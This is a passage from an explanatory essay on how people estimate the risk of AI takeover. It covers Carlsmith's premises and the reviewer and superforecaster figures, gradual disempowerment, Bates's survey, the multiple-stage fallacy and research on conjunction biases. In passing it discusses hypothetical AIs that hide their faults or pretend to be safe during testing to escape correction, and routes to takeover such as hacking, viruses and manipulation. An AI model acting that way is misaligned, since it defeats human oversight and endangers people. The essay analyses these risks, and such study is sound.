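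Barnett and colleagues also reject the book's sharp division between a time when AI is too weak to kill everyone and a time when any attempt would succeed. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but cannot conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can find and correct their faults. That would help only if people found the faults in time, and an AI waiting for a better opportunity would try to hide them.

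A defender of the pessimists answered the charge that their view is untestable with the example of a burning house with a dog inside. If the fire grows, those who expected it to go out are proved wrong. But until the end, no observation can distinguish the prediction that the dog will die from the prediction that it will somehow survive. On this reasoning, the optimist's view is equally untestable. Critics replied that the two views are not always equally untestable, because a theory compatible with any observation differs from one that some observation could refute. Another participant thought that a claim might well be true even if nobody could check it in time, but that great confidence in such a claim should be distrusted.

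People are confident that Stockfish will win because it has played many recorded games against opponents of known strength. There is no such record of AIs fighting civilisations, so the prediction that the AI would win has to rest on an estimate of its strength. Lawfare's review of the book therefore treats whether a misaligned AI would succeed as an open question.

Ruling out methods still has some use. No amount of intelligence makes a physically impossible weapon work, and the fewer methods remain, the closer the AI comes to the position of a strong chess player with only a king and pawns. Some of the remaining methods will also be unsurprising. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a forum post, suggests that if a superintelligence found a better way to transmit electricity, for example, people would probably have at least considered it already.

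### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to human powerlessness in which no AI attacks anyone. This route doesn't require any of the five tools, a sudden jump in ability or a coordinated attempt to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and these systems cannot function without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of national output for over a century. People can buy coffee because somebody finds their work useful enough to pay them for it. If AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply, money will stop flowing mainly to workers, and businesses will have less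 reason to provide what workers want.

People could gradually lose control to AI without anyone intending it. A company that insists on close human supervision loses business to one that does not. Workers stop training for jobs that AI may soon do, which makes it more likely that AI will do them. A state that relies on taxes from AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to have trouble stopping the process even if they notice it, because companies that profit from AI can use their wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might otherwise restrain them.

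In relative disempowerment, the milder version, people may be richer than today but direct an ever smaller share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, which could end in human extinction. Either version counts as a takeover if it leaves AI systems in lasting control, though not under Greenblatt's narrower definition.

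Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this account each loss of human influence leads to the next, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies argue about new technology, organise against it and sometimes change course. Jedlička still expects disruption, and thinks some of the most serious may come from how people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, not only from the AI itself.

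The objection is a good one, although Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance and argue that competition would wear it down. Whether competition would do so depends largely on how much it costs to keep people in charge. A country could probably afford to give up 1% of its output for this for a long time, but probably not half.

### Does each alternative suffice by itself?

A disjunctive argument works only if each alternative is enough on its own. One critic tested this by restating Soares's model as three conditions, any of which was supposed to make human extinction likely: that humanity has less than twenty years to prepare for AGI, that alignment is not fairly easy, or that the researchers are not competent. For the first condition to be enough, extinction would have to be likely even if alignment were fairly easy and the researchers were competent. The critic saw no way to defend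 this without further assumptions that must also hold, such as that AIs will almost certainly not care whether people survive.

The pessimist in this exchange replied that humanity might have two years, not twenty. Having only two years would make failure more likely, but having under two years is also less probable than having under twenty. In general, a more severe condition is more plausibly enough to cause failure but less likely to hold. The pessimist also asked why anyone should assume that people will be fine unless a list of things goes wrong. The critic answered that assuming doom needs an argument just as much.

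Pessimists sometimes present their own case as a conjunction. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* argues that early AGIs will by default not value human survival, that such AIs will want to kill everyone if they can, and that they will soon be able to. Ruin follows if there is also no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination. The conclusion needs all of these premises, but a premise can hold in more than one way. For instance, great speed, mathematical ability or large numbers might each be enough to make an AI able to win.

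The same problem affects the tools of takeover. A virus can kill people but cannot keep a power station running, and hacking a weapons system achieves little if its operators disconnect it the same day. Suppose each of five tools independently has a 60% chance of working. If any one were enough for a takeover, the chance of success would be 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%.

Suppose every tool belongs to a route with four steps: getting the tool, staying hidden, finding help, and keeping the hardware running afterwards. If each step has a 60% chance, a single route succeeds 0.6^4, or about 13%, of the time. The chance that at least one of the five routes works is then about 50%. That is far below 99%, but several unlikely routes can still add up to a serious risk. This calculation treats the routes as independent. If all five depend on the same step of staying hidden, so that discovery ruins every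 route at once, the chance falls to about 42%.

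## Estimates made by multiplying premises

The probabilities in the last few examples are invented, but some writers have tried to estimate real ones. They state each premise, estimate how likely it is if the earlier ones are true, and multiply the figures. Anyone who disagrees with the result can then look for the premise responsible and change its probability.

### Six premises and their product

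The usual starting point is the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk. Carlsmith estimated the chance that AIs seeking power over people would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By "existential catastrophe" he meant, loosely, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be.

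His argument concerns AIs that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. These AIs also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such AIs at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
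| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some AIs in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

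Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. The two premises he put at 40% lower it most. On the third premise, he expected it to be very difficult to build a useful AI that would never seek power under any conditions. But an AI only has to behave well in the conditions it will actually meet, and people can limit its abilities and monitor it. He was unsure how hard it would be to ensure good behavior in those conditions. He also expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous AIs before release, unless they successfully pretended to be safe.

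The fourth premise involves a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent it. Smaller accidents would probably have warned them. He still thought such damage was more likely than not if the earlier premises held, because the least careful organisations would use risky AIs and the others would feel pressure to keep up.

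Carlsmith called his result a lower bound on the probability of the kind of catastrophe he considered, because it could happen even if some of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. His estimate excludes catastrophes in which people use AI against one another and those in which misaligned AIs do harm without seeking power.

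In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new figures for the separate premises. The 65% for the first premise dates from 2021. A reader who thinks progress since then has made that premise certain can use 100% instead, which raises the product to about 8%.

Carlsmith also reduced the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, to check whether using six steps had lowered his estimate. The product was again about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his figures consistent.

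### Where the tools of takeover come in

Carlsmith discusses viruses, robots and hacking under his fifth premise, which concerns whether AIs that seek power would get it, rather than giving them premises of their own. His list includes the weapons, robots and manipulation found in earlier lists, along with lobbying against regulation and attacking supplies of food, water and energy. He adds that an AI's main route to power could be peaceful, such as selling useful services.

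Only the fifth premise covers whether any tool or combination of tools is enough to defeat humanity, but two earlier premises also make assumptions about means. The first requires AIs that are better than any human at some task such as hacking or persuasion, and the fourth requires them to do a great deal of damage.

The 40% therefore covers many possible routes. Someone who becomes convinced that a particular weapon is impossible has to decide how much of the 40% depended on it. If half did, the total falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. If takeover were shown to be nearly impossible, the total would fall almost to zero. If AIs that had done a trillion dollars of damage were certain to go on and win, the total would rise to only about 13%, since the first four premises would still have to hold. On these figures, showing that takeover is easy would not be enough to make catastrophe likely.

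### What other people gave for the same premises

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report, and twelve of them gave probabilities. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The lowest came from the philosopher David Thorstad and the highest from Soares, who thought the chain of premises itself biased people towards low numbers.

The foundation later paid for estimates from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Good Judgment, a company that organises such forecasts, first had them work alone and then let them challenge one another online. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) reports the medians of their final forecasts, from May 2023. The table compares these with his own figures and those of three reviewers: Kokotajlo, Thorstad and Leopold Aschenbrenner,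 who later worked at OpenAI.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Aschenbrenner | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 77% | 25% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 40% | 0.1% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 65% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 20% | 0.5% |
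| 6. This is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 50% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo and Thorstad almost agreed about when such AIs would be feasible, and they gave the same figure for the last premise. Most of the gap between their estimates comes from two other premises. Kokotajlo's probability that alignment would be difficult was 750 times Thorstad's, and his probability that humanity would lose power was 190 times Thorstad's.

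Aschenbrenner differed from Carlsmith on three premises, by less than a factor of three on each, yet his overall estimate was ten times lower. He thought people could correct misbehaving AIs fairly easily, with help from other AIs and from control over computing power, unless AI abilities jumped suddenly or many AIs kept up the same deception for a long time. He also thought the goals of uncorrected AIs would probably be only slightly wrong, and might even be better than human goals.

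The superforecasters' estimates for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But their estimates for the last three multiply to only 0.5%, against his 25%. They differed most on whether damage by power-seeking AIs would grow into a permanent loss of human power, where their estimate was an eighth of his.

The superforecasters also disagreed with Carlsmith about whether such a loss would be a catastrophe, which he regarded as largely an ethical question. It would not be a catastrophe if the AIs in charge made the future about as good as people would have. This sixth premise does not affect whether a takeover happens, so an estimate of takeover can leave it out. Without it, Carlsmith's figures multiply to a 5.4% chance of takeover by 2070, and the superforecasters' to about 0.5%.

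The superforecasters' median estimates for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. The product of the medians for each premise need not equal the median of the overall estimates. Some reviewers also suspected a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which multiplying a long chain of premises tends to give too low a probability. Kokotajlo's figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%, which was not limited to cases where all six premises hold.

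The estimates also depend a good deal on definitions. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that the kind of AI Carlsmith describes would be feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. In his summary, Carlsmith acknowledges that the two thresholds differ but questions whether they differ that much. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, AGI beyond human control would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the 40% by the 6% gives 2.4%, which is higher than their 1% estimate partly because it covers another 130 years.

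Forecasters can also split the first premise into parts. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied the probabilities of the requirements for AI that would transform the economy, and put the chance of meeting them all by 2043 below 1%. If that estimate were right, disagreements about the later premises would hardly matter before 2043.

### Starting from survival

A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post about Carlsmith's work, objected that an estimate of 5% means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which the commenter thought was a lot of confidence. The two statements are mathematically equivalent, but the 5% figure invites readers to ask why anybody should expect a catastrophe, while the 95% figure invites them to ask what will prevent it.

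Three philosophers built an estimate around the second question. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
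- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The philosophers therefore multiply the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. It is about 66% if each chance is 10%, and 0.01% if each is 90%. A person who gives the four stories success chances of 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, in the order above, gets a 21.6% probability of destruction. Another who gives them 5%, 30%, 20% and 10% gets about 48%.

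Cappelen and colleagues find problems with each story. Money and talent keep improving AI, and millions of AIs might threaten humanity even if each were no smarter than a person. Under a ban, every country would have to give up the benefits of advanced AI for thousands of years. AIs and people may compete for resources. Oversight would have to become ever more reliable as AIs became more powerful, and companies might use any extra safety to justify building something riskier. They conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%".

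Their argument for 5% demands less of an optimist than it may seem to. They point out that if the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity, an optimist who wants to get below 5% needs alignment or oversight to succeed at least 75% of the time in the remaining cases. They call such attitudes "quite strong", but a 50% chance that alignment succeeds, and a 50% chance that oversight succeeds if alignment fails, already give 75%. The 80% for the plateaus is harder to defend, at least over the few thousand years the estimate covers.

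Soares holds that humanity needs many things to go right, while Cappelen and colleagues require only one success and can still reach an alarming estimate. Reversing the argument in this way still leaves the estimate dependent on how many steps an author lists. A fifth survival story with a 50% chance would halve 6.25% to about 3%. Cappelen and colleagues mention some candidates for further stories, such as misaligned AIs that keep one another in check indefinitely, but treat them as special cases of the four.

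The figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. They cover a period extending thousands of years beyond 2070, and "destruction" includes extinction, a drastic fall in population, and people losing the ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. "Destruction" does not include political control by AIs alone, which would count as a takeover if it lasted.

Cappelen and colleagues set aside how AIs would destroy humanity and define extremely powerful AI as AI with the abilities needed to do it. Any doubt about weapons or robots therefore becomes a doubt about whether such AI will ever exist. A difficulty that lasts fifty years gives little reason for optimism, because the technical plateau has to last for millennia.

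### Typical results and averages

When people's estimates differ widely, it is also unclear which summary figure a government or charity should use. The overall estimates from the twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report have a median of just under 3% but an average of about 17%, because a few very high estimates raise the average.

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk for *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an essay written for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund. The survey's six questions, adapted from Carlsmith's premises, assumed that somebody would invent AGI at some point and excluded disasters that people deliberately ordered an AI to cause. The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%.

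Bates thought that this calculation hid how much the respondents disagreed. A computer therefore picked one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another's to the second, and so on, and multiplied the six. After 5,000 repetitions, about half of the totals were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or more. The headline figure was 1.6%, a geometric mean of the odds. (To find this, convert each probability to odds, multiply all the odds together, take the root that matches how many there are, and convert back to a probability.)

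A smaller example shows why the results are so lopsided. Suppose two premises are each equally likely to deserve a probability of 10% or 90%, independently of each other. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their average is 25%, the same as the product of the two average probabilities (50% × 50%), but three of the four are 9% or lower because one low probability is enough to make the product low. The more uncertain premises there are, the further the typical product falls below the average.

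So the risk can be probably small and still be large on average. For a bet, or for a decision about how much to spend on prevention, the average is the right figure. One reader of the essay gave the example of a bet that you win if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives about 10%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, you would gain an average of $5 a game over many such pairs of coins, but anyone relying on the 10% figure would turn the bet down.

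The same reasoning undermines the 1.6% estimate. If about 5% of the simulated worlds carry a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5% to the overall probability. Bates replied to such criticism that the whole distribution mattered more than the choice of average.

The distribution does matter for some decisions. Bates argues that if the true risk is probably either very low or very high, it is worth spending a great deal to find out which. The most informative question in the survey was whether people could stop an AI that already had some power from taking control of everything. Respondents as a whole gave a 57% chance that people could not, while the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert gave 76%. This was the survey's largest gap between the self-described experts and the whole group. The question is roughly Carlsmith's fifth premise, on which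 he and the superforecasters also differed most.

Another weakness, which Bates acknowledges, is that the simulation mixes different people's answers as if the steps were unrelated. Someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about the rest for the same reason. Another reader imagined one forecaster who gives 10% to all six steps, for a total of one in a million, and a second who gives 99% to all six, for a total of 94%. If the simulation takes three answers from each forecaster, it gets about 0.1%, which neither of them believes, whereas the average of their totals is 47%.

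Bates checked how much this mattered by keeping each person's answers together. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 2.3%, and the ordinary average was about 17%. The estimates are therefore still lopsided, though the original typical figure was somewhat too low.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that probabilities of this kind are too unreliable to guide policy. Carlsmith's own account partly supports this objection. When he assigned low and high probabilities to his six premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations were most vivid to him. He also suspected that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and noted that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about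 it.

Asking other people for estimates does not solve the problem. Bates's respondents came largely from the same circles. Superforecasters have good records, but mostly on questions that resolve fairly soon, and nobody can yet score a forecast for 2070. Partly for this reason, and partly because their written arguments had not persuaded him, Carlsmith lowered his confidence only somewhat after seeing their figures. One reader of *Superforecasting the premises* had taken part in a separate tournament on extinction risks. This reader doubted that most superforecasters there had studied the arguments in depth, and recalled hardly any debate in their own group.

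Carlsmith gives two replies to doubts of this kind. First, phrases such as "significant risk" are just as uncertain as numbers, and they hide disagreement, since someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% can both use them. Second, people who have to act cannot avoid judging how large the risk is. A government that spends nothing on preventing an AI catastrophe is acting as if the risk is low, even if nobody has put a number on it.

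These replies justify making estimates, but they do not make the totals accurate. The comparisons between forecasters are more useful than the totals, because they show that forecasters whose estimates of the outcome differ a hundredfold may still agree on half of the premises. How much accuracy a policy needs depends on what it costs. Bates argued that many cheap precautions would be worth paying for whether the risk were 1% or 10%. But giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI to avoid a catastrophe might make sense if the risk is high and be a serious mistake if it is low, and the published estimates are too far apart for a government to know which is the case.

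## How people misjudge joined probabilities

Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy, which some of Carlsmith's reviewers suspected in his report. A person can make almost any event look unlikely, even one that later happens, by splitting it into enough stages and giving each a modest probability.

### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky's example was a forecast by Nate Silver, the statistician who founded FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver described "six stages of doom" that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him roughly an even chance at each. Six even chances multiply to 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver later admitted "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

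One failed forecast proves little, since events with a 2% chance happen about one time in fifty. The method's estimate partway through the race is stronger evidence against it. Once Trump had survived four stages, two remained, each with an even chance, so the method gave him a 25% chance of the nomination. By Yudkowsky's account, betting markets gave him 74%. In retrospect, Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* judged the nomination nearly inevitable by early February 2016, when the first states were only beginning to vote.

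Each stage that Trump survived was evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, so his chance at the next stage should have gone up. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that Trump is a weak candidate, who survives each stage 40% of the time, and a 20% chance that he is a strong one, who survives each stage 90% of the time. His chance at the first stage is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 50%, the same as Silver's. After that the two forecasts separate:

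| Stage | Even chance every time | Forecaster who learns from earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 58% |
| 3 | 50% | 68% |
| 4 | 50% | 77% |
| 5 | 50% | 83% |
| 6 | 50% | 87% |
| All six | 1.6% | 11% |

The forecaster who learns also starts out doubtful, but gives Trump seven times the chance Silver did. After four stages, this forecaster puts the chance of surviving the last two at 72%, close to the market odds. Both columns use multiplication, but only the second uses the right conditional probabilities.

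### What goes wrong in a chain

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes Yudkowsky's own three-part account of the fallacy. People don't revise their later estimates enough when they assume the earlier stages have happened, as in Silver's forecast. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, and so treat an optional stage as necessary. They also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so every extra stage lowers the joint probability.

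A dialogue between an invented pessimist and an invented sceptic gives a numerical example of this last habit. If a claim has a 90% chance of being true and somebody splits it into 24 parts, each part needs a probability of about 99.6%. Few people would give such a high figure for anything uncertain. Someone who gives each part 95%, which may feel generous, gets only 29% for the whole claim.

A 2023 analysis concluded that critics of multi-step estimates worry too much about overlooked alternatives and too little about conditioning each probability on the earlier premises being true. In most of the ways Carlsmith's catastrophe could happen, all or nearly all of his premises would be true, so the alternatives add little to the total probability. But a single assumption can affect a person's estimates at several stages. Someone who thinks companies usually resist bad incentives will doubt both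 that they will build dangerous AI and that they will release it carelessly. If companies do build it, that is a reason to trust the assumption less when estimating the chance of careless release, but people rarely revise such basic assumptions while estimating a series of probabilities.

The analysis compared this to trading shares. A trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday should hesitate to do the same with Boeing on Thursday, even if the reasons for the four trades are unrelated. Similarly, a sceptic who imagines the pessimists being right about three stages should give more weight to the pessimists' view of the fourth.

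The writer put only 75% confidence in these claims and had seen no good evidence that estimates made in stages are too low on average. One reader jokingly used the staged method to argue against itself. In the reader's example, a forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, 80% for the second, and so on down to 50% for the sixth, which leaves only an 8% chance of not underestimating any stage.

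### When the charge is fair

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises is valid as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Anyone who accuses an estimate of the fallacy therefore has to identify which probability is wrong, or which other route to the outcome the estimate leaves out.

Harms tried to do this with a philosophy blogger's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The blogger gave a 90% chance that people eventually build AIs able to seize power, 30% that ordinary training leaves them dangerously misaligned, 30% that better alignment methods also fail, 40% that people fail to catch and ban the AIs in time, and 80% that the AIs can then win. The product is 2.6%.

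The blogger knew about the fallacy and denied committing it. He had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He also thought his case differed from Silver's, because a candidate who survives three stages will probably survive the rest, whereas a world with misaligned AIs may still have good ways to stop them.

Harms objected that the blogger had relied on general uncertainty about each step, which makes little sense after someone has imagined a world in such detail. He also named routes that the five stages leave out, including deliberate misuse and gradual disempowerment. Omitting misuse matters less, because the blogger had estimated it separately at 8%. The conditional estimates are more doubtful. If ordinary training has failed to make AIs safe, alignment is probably harder than the blogger believed, and the companies may be less competent. If this lowers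 the chance that better methods work from 70% to 50%, and the chance that people catch the AIs in time from 60% to 40%, the total rises from 2.6% to 6.5%, with the other three estimates unchanged.

The blogger's other defence was that people often make the opposite mistake and fail to multiply at all. Even a short argument can depend on many unstated premises. Someone who gives AI takeover an 80% chance may never have asked what it requires. If it requires five things to be true, 80% overall means an average of almost 96% for each, given the ones before it. The claim has these requirements even if nobody lists them.

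### The same trick in reverse

Pessimists can also misuse a chain of conditions. In the dialogue, the pessimist argues that perhaps two dozen things will change by the time people can no longer correct an AI, and that nobody could prepare for all of them on the first attempt. The sceptic asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy again, with a long list making survival seem unlikely. The same reasoning would have shown that nobody could build a program that makes pleasing pictures, because it would have to learn hands, birds, composition and colour separately. Such programs exist because learning one of these things helps with the others.

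The pessimist in the dialogue has no good answer, but a commenter suggested what evidence would help. If developers keep noticing problems only after they occur, each repair is a reason to expect the next problem to surprise them too. There is more reason for hope if they regularly prevent problems. The sceptic's question also applies to Soares's list of things that must go right, though less strongly because he did not multiply the items' probabilities.

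Harms gives an example of a chain that exaggerates danger. Suppose somebody estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and gives every year 99% because that feels about right for a distant year such as 2093. Over the century, that comes to a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. The estimator has no particular reason to expect disaster in any of those years, and the total comes almost entirely from an unwillingness to go above 99%.

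A list of alternatives can have the same effect. If a person won't go below 1% for any proposed method of takeover, a hundred independent methods also give 63%. Pessimists rarely do this calculation. They more often call the case "disjunctive" and let readers assume that the total must be large. One commenter used cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) to show that the same person can push an estimate either way. An opponent lists everything that has to go right, including the company's survival and the family's cooperation. A supporter lists the many ways in which future technology might recover a person's memories and says that all of them would have to fail for cryonics not to work.

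### Gambles, scenarios and forecasts

In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) had people choose between two gambles, one on a single event and one on a combination of events. People judged the combination too much by the probabilities of its parts, so they overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

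If nine in ten marbles in a bag are red, and you put each one back after drawing it, the chance of drawing red seven times in a row is 0.9^7, or 48%. Someone thinking of the 90% chance on each draw may wrongly prefer betting on this to an even bet. If only one marble in ten is red, the chance of drawing red at least once in seven tries is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%, but someone thinking of the 10% chance on each draw may wrongly prefer the even bet.

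Bar-Hillel's result is a problem for believers in takeover stories, because a story made of plausible steps is less likely than it sounds. It is equally a problem for sceptics who dismiss each route to takeover as improbable without adding up the probabilities of all the routes. The result also shows that the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people underestimate a chain of events by multiplying probabilities that are too low, doesn't describe ordinary intuition, since people who don't calculate tend to overestimate such chains.

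In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) found a more basic mistake, the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two things together as more probable than one of them alone. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet 85% chose the second description. In a similar question, another group chose which description to bet on to win $10, and 56% still got it wrong. In a version that asked people to rate each description, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake.

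The experiment closest to AI forecasting involved 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

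Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank possible findings by probability. One finding was that he had killed an employee, and 23% of students ranked it above the finding that he was a drug addict. The share was 50% among other students, whose version added that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. The motive excludes killings for any other reason, so it can only lower the probability.

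A scenario such as *AI 2027* has to include causes and motives, so it is likely to feel more probable than it is. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but were a misleading way to judge its probability. Reassuring stories have the same weakness. A plan for containing AI is also a series of likely steps, and people who picture it succeeding may overlook the many ways it could fail, each of them unlikely.

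The Istanbul result can also be read in the pessimists' favour. The two groups' estimates cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which is wrong. Forecasters who saw nothing about Poland may have guessed too low because they did not think of a way for relations to collapse. Likewise, people who can't imagine how an AI would take over may give too low a figure until somebody describes a route. Also, Tversky and Kahneman chose their problems to provoke errors, so their percentages do not show how often people make such mistakes in general.

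### Lists with something missing

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied how an incomplete list of causes affects people's estimates. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Theirs showed why a car might not start, with six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, and one for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch, but some saw a tree with three of the named branches missing.

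The same researchers give the figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, so their share for "all other problems" should have been 46.8%. It was only about double the first group's, and they assigned most of the missing failures to the remaining branches. In a second study, people who saw shortened trees also thought the car less likely to fail at all. Professional mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience were hardly better than the students at noticing the gaps.

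Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations and found that a broad cause was people's tendency to give too little weight to possibilities that do not come to mind. This finding counts against both a sceptic who feels safe from AI after ruling out nanotechnology, viruses and hacking, and an author who treats a list of four ways humanity could survive as nearly complete. Both lists probably have larger gaps than a mechanic's list of reasons a car won't start, because mechanics see such cars every week, while nobody has seen an AI takeover or humanity surviving superintelligence.

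How finely a list is divided also affects people's judgments. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch of the tree into two made its contents seem more important. Tversky and Koehler (1994) built a general theory of such effects in *Support Theory*. Spelling out the possibilities within a claim, which they called unpacking, raises its judged probability, and spelling out the possibilities within its alternative lowers it, even though the evidence stays the same.

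In a later test, 32 men with experience planning searches estimated the chance that a fictional missing person had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left gave a higher probability than those who first considered how the person might still be inside.

Unpacking is most damaging to arguments based on the number of routes to takeover. People who make these arguments can make takeover seem more likely by dividing hacking into attacks on banks, power stations and weapons, without offering any new evidence that an AI could carry out one of them. Sceptics can make takeover seem less likely by dividing human resistance into armies, police, hackers and engineers who can shut the AI down.

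However, longer lists do not always raise an estimate, as Karmarkar (2022) notes in a review of the research. In an experiment by Edward Wisniewski and his colleagues, people judged a whole category less likely when it was unpacked into atypical examples than when they saw only its name. A list that begins with proteins ordered by mail and mosquito-sized drones might therefore make takeover seem less likely than the plain statement that an AI could find some way to win.

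### Checks for an estimator

Small changes to a question can prevent many of these errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage had had a heart attack and were also over 55. In the original version, 65% of the students gave the second group a higher figure than the first, which is impossible. When another group first estimated the percentage of men over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. Asking for numbers of men out of 100 instead of percentages reduced it to 25%, and making both changes reduced it to 11%.

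Someone estimating takeover risk can make both changes. They can imagine 100 futures in which somebody builds AI capable of defeating humanity, estimate in how many of them such an AI wants power over people, and then estimate in how many of those nobody stops it. Counting futures this way helps them see that each later group has to fit inside the earlier one. This prevents impossible answers, but it does not make the guesses accurate.

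Harms's dispute with the blogger suggests another check, which is to assume the early stages have already happened and see what probability remains. If ordinary training and better alignment methods have both failed, the blogger's figures leave a 32% chance of catastrophe (0.4 × 0.8 for the last two stages). Someone who would think catastrophe much more likely than that in such a world should raise the later estimates. Silver could have asked in advance whether he would give Trump only a 25% chance after four successes.

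It also helps to combine several stages into one and estimate the probability again, as Carlsmith did when he reduced six premises to three. If the overall probabilities differ, one version contains a bad conditional estimate or a stage that the outcome does not need. A stage that is almost certain should be given a probability of at least 99% or left out.

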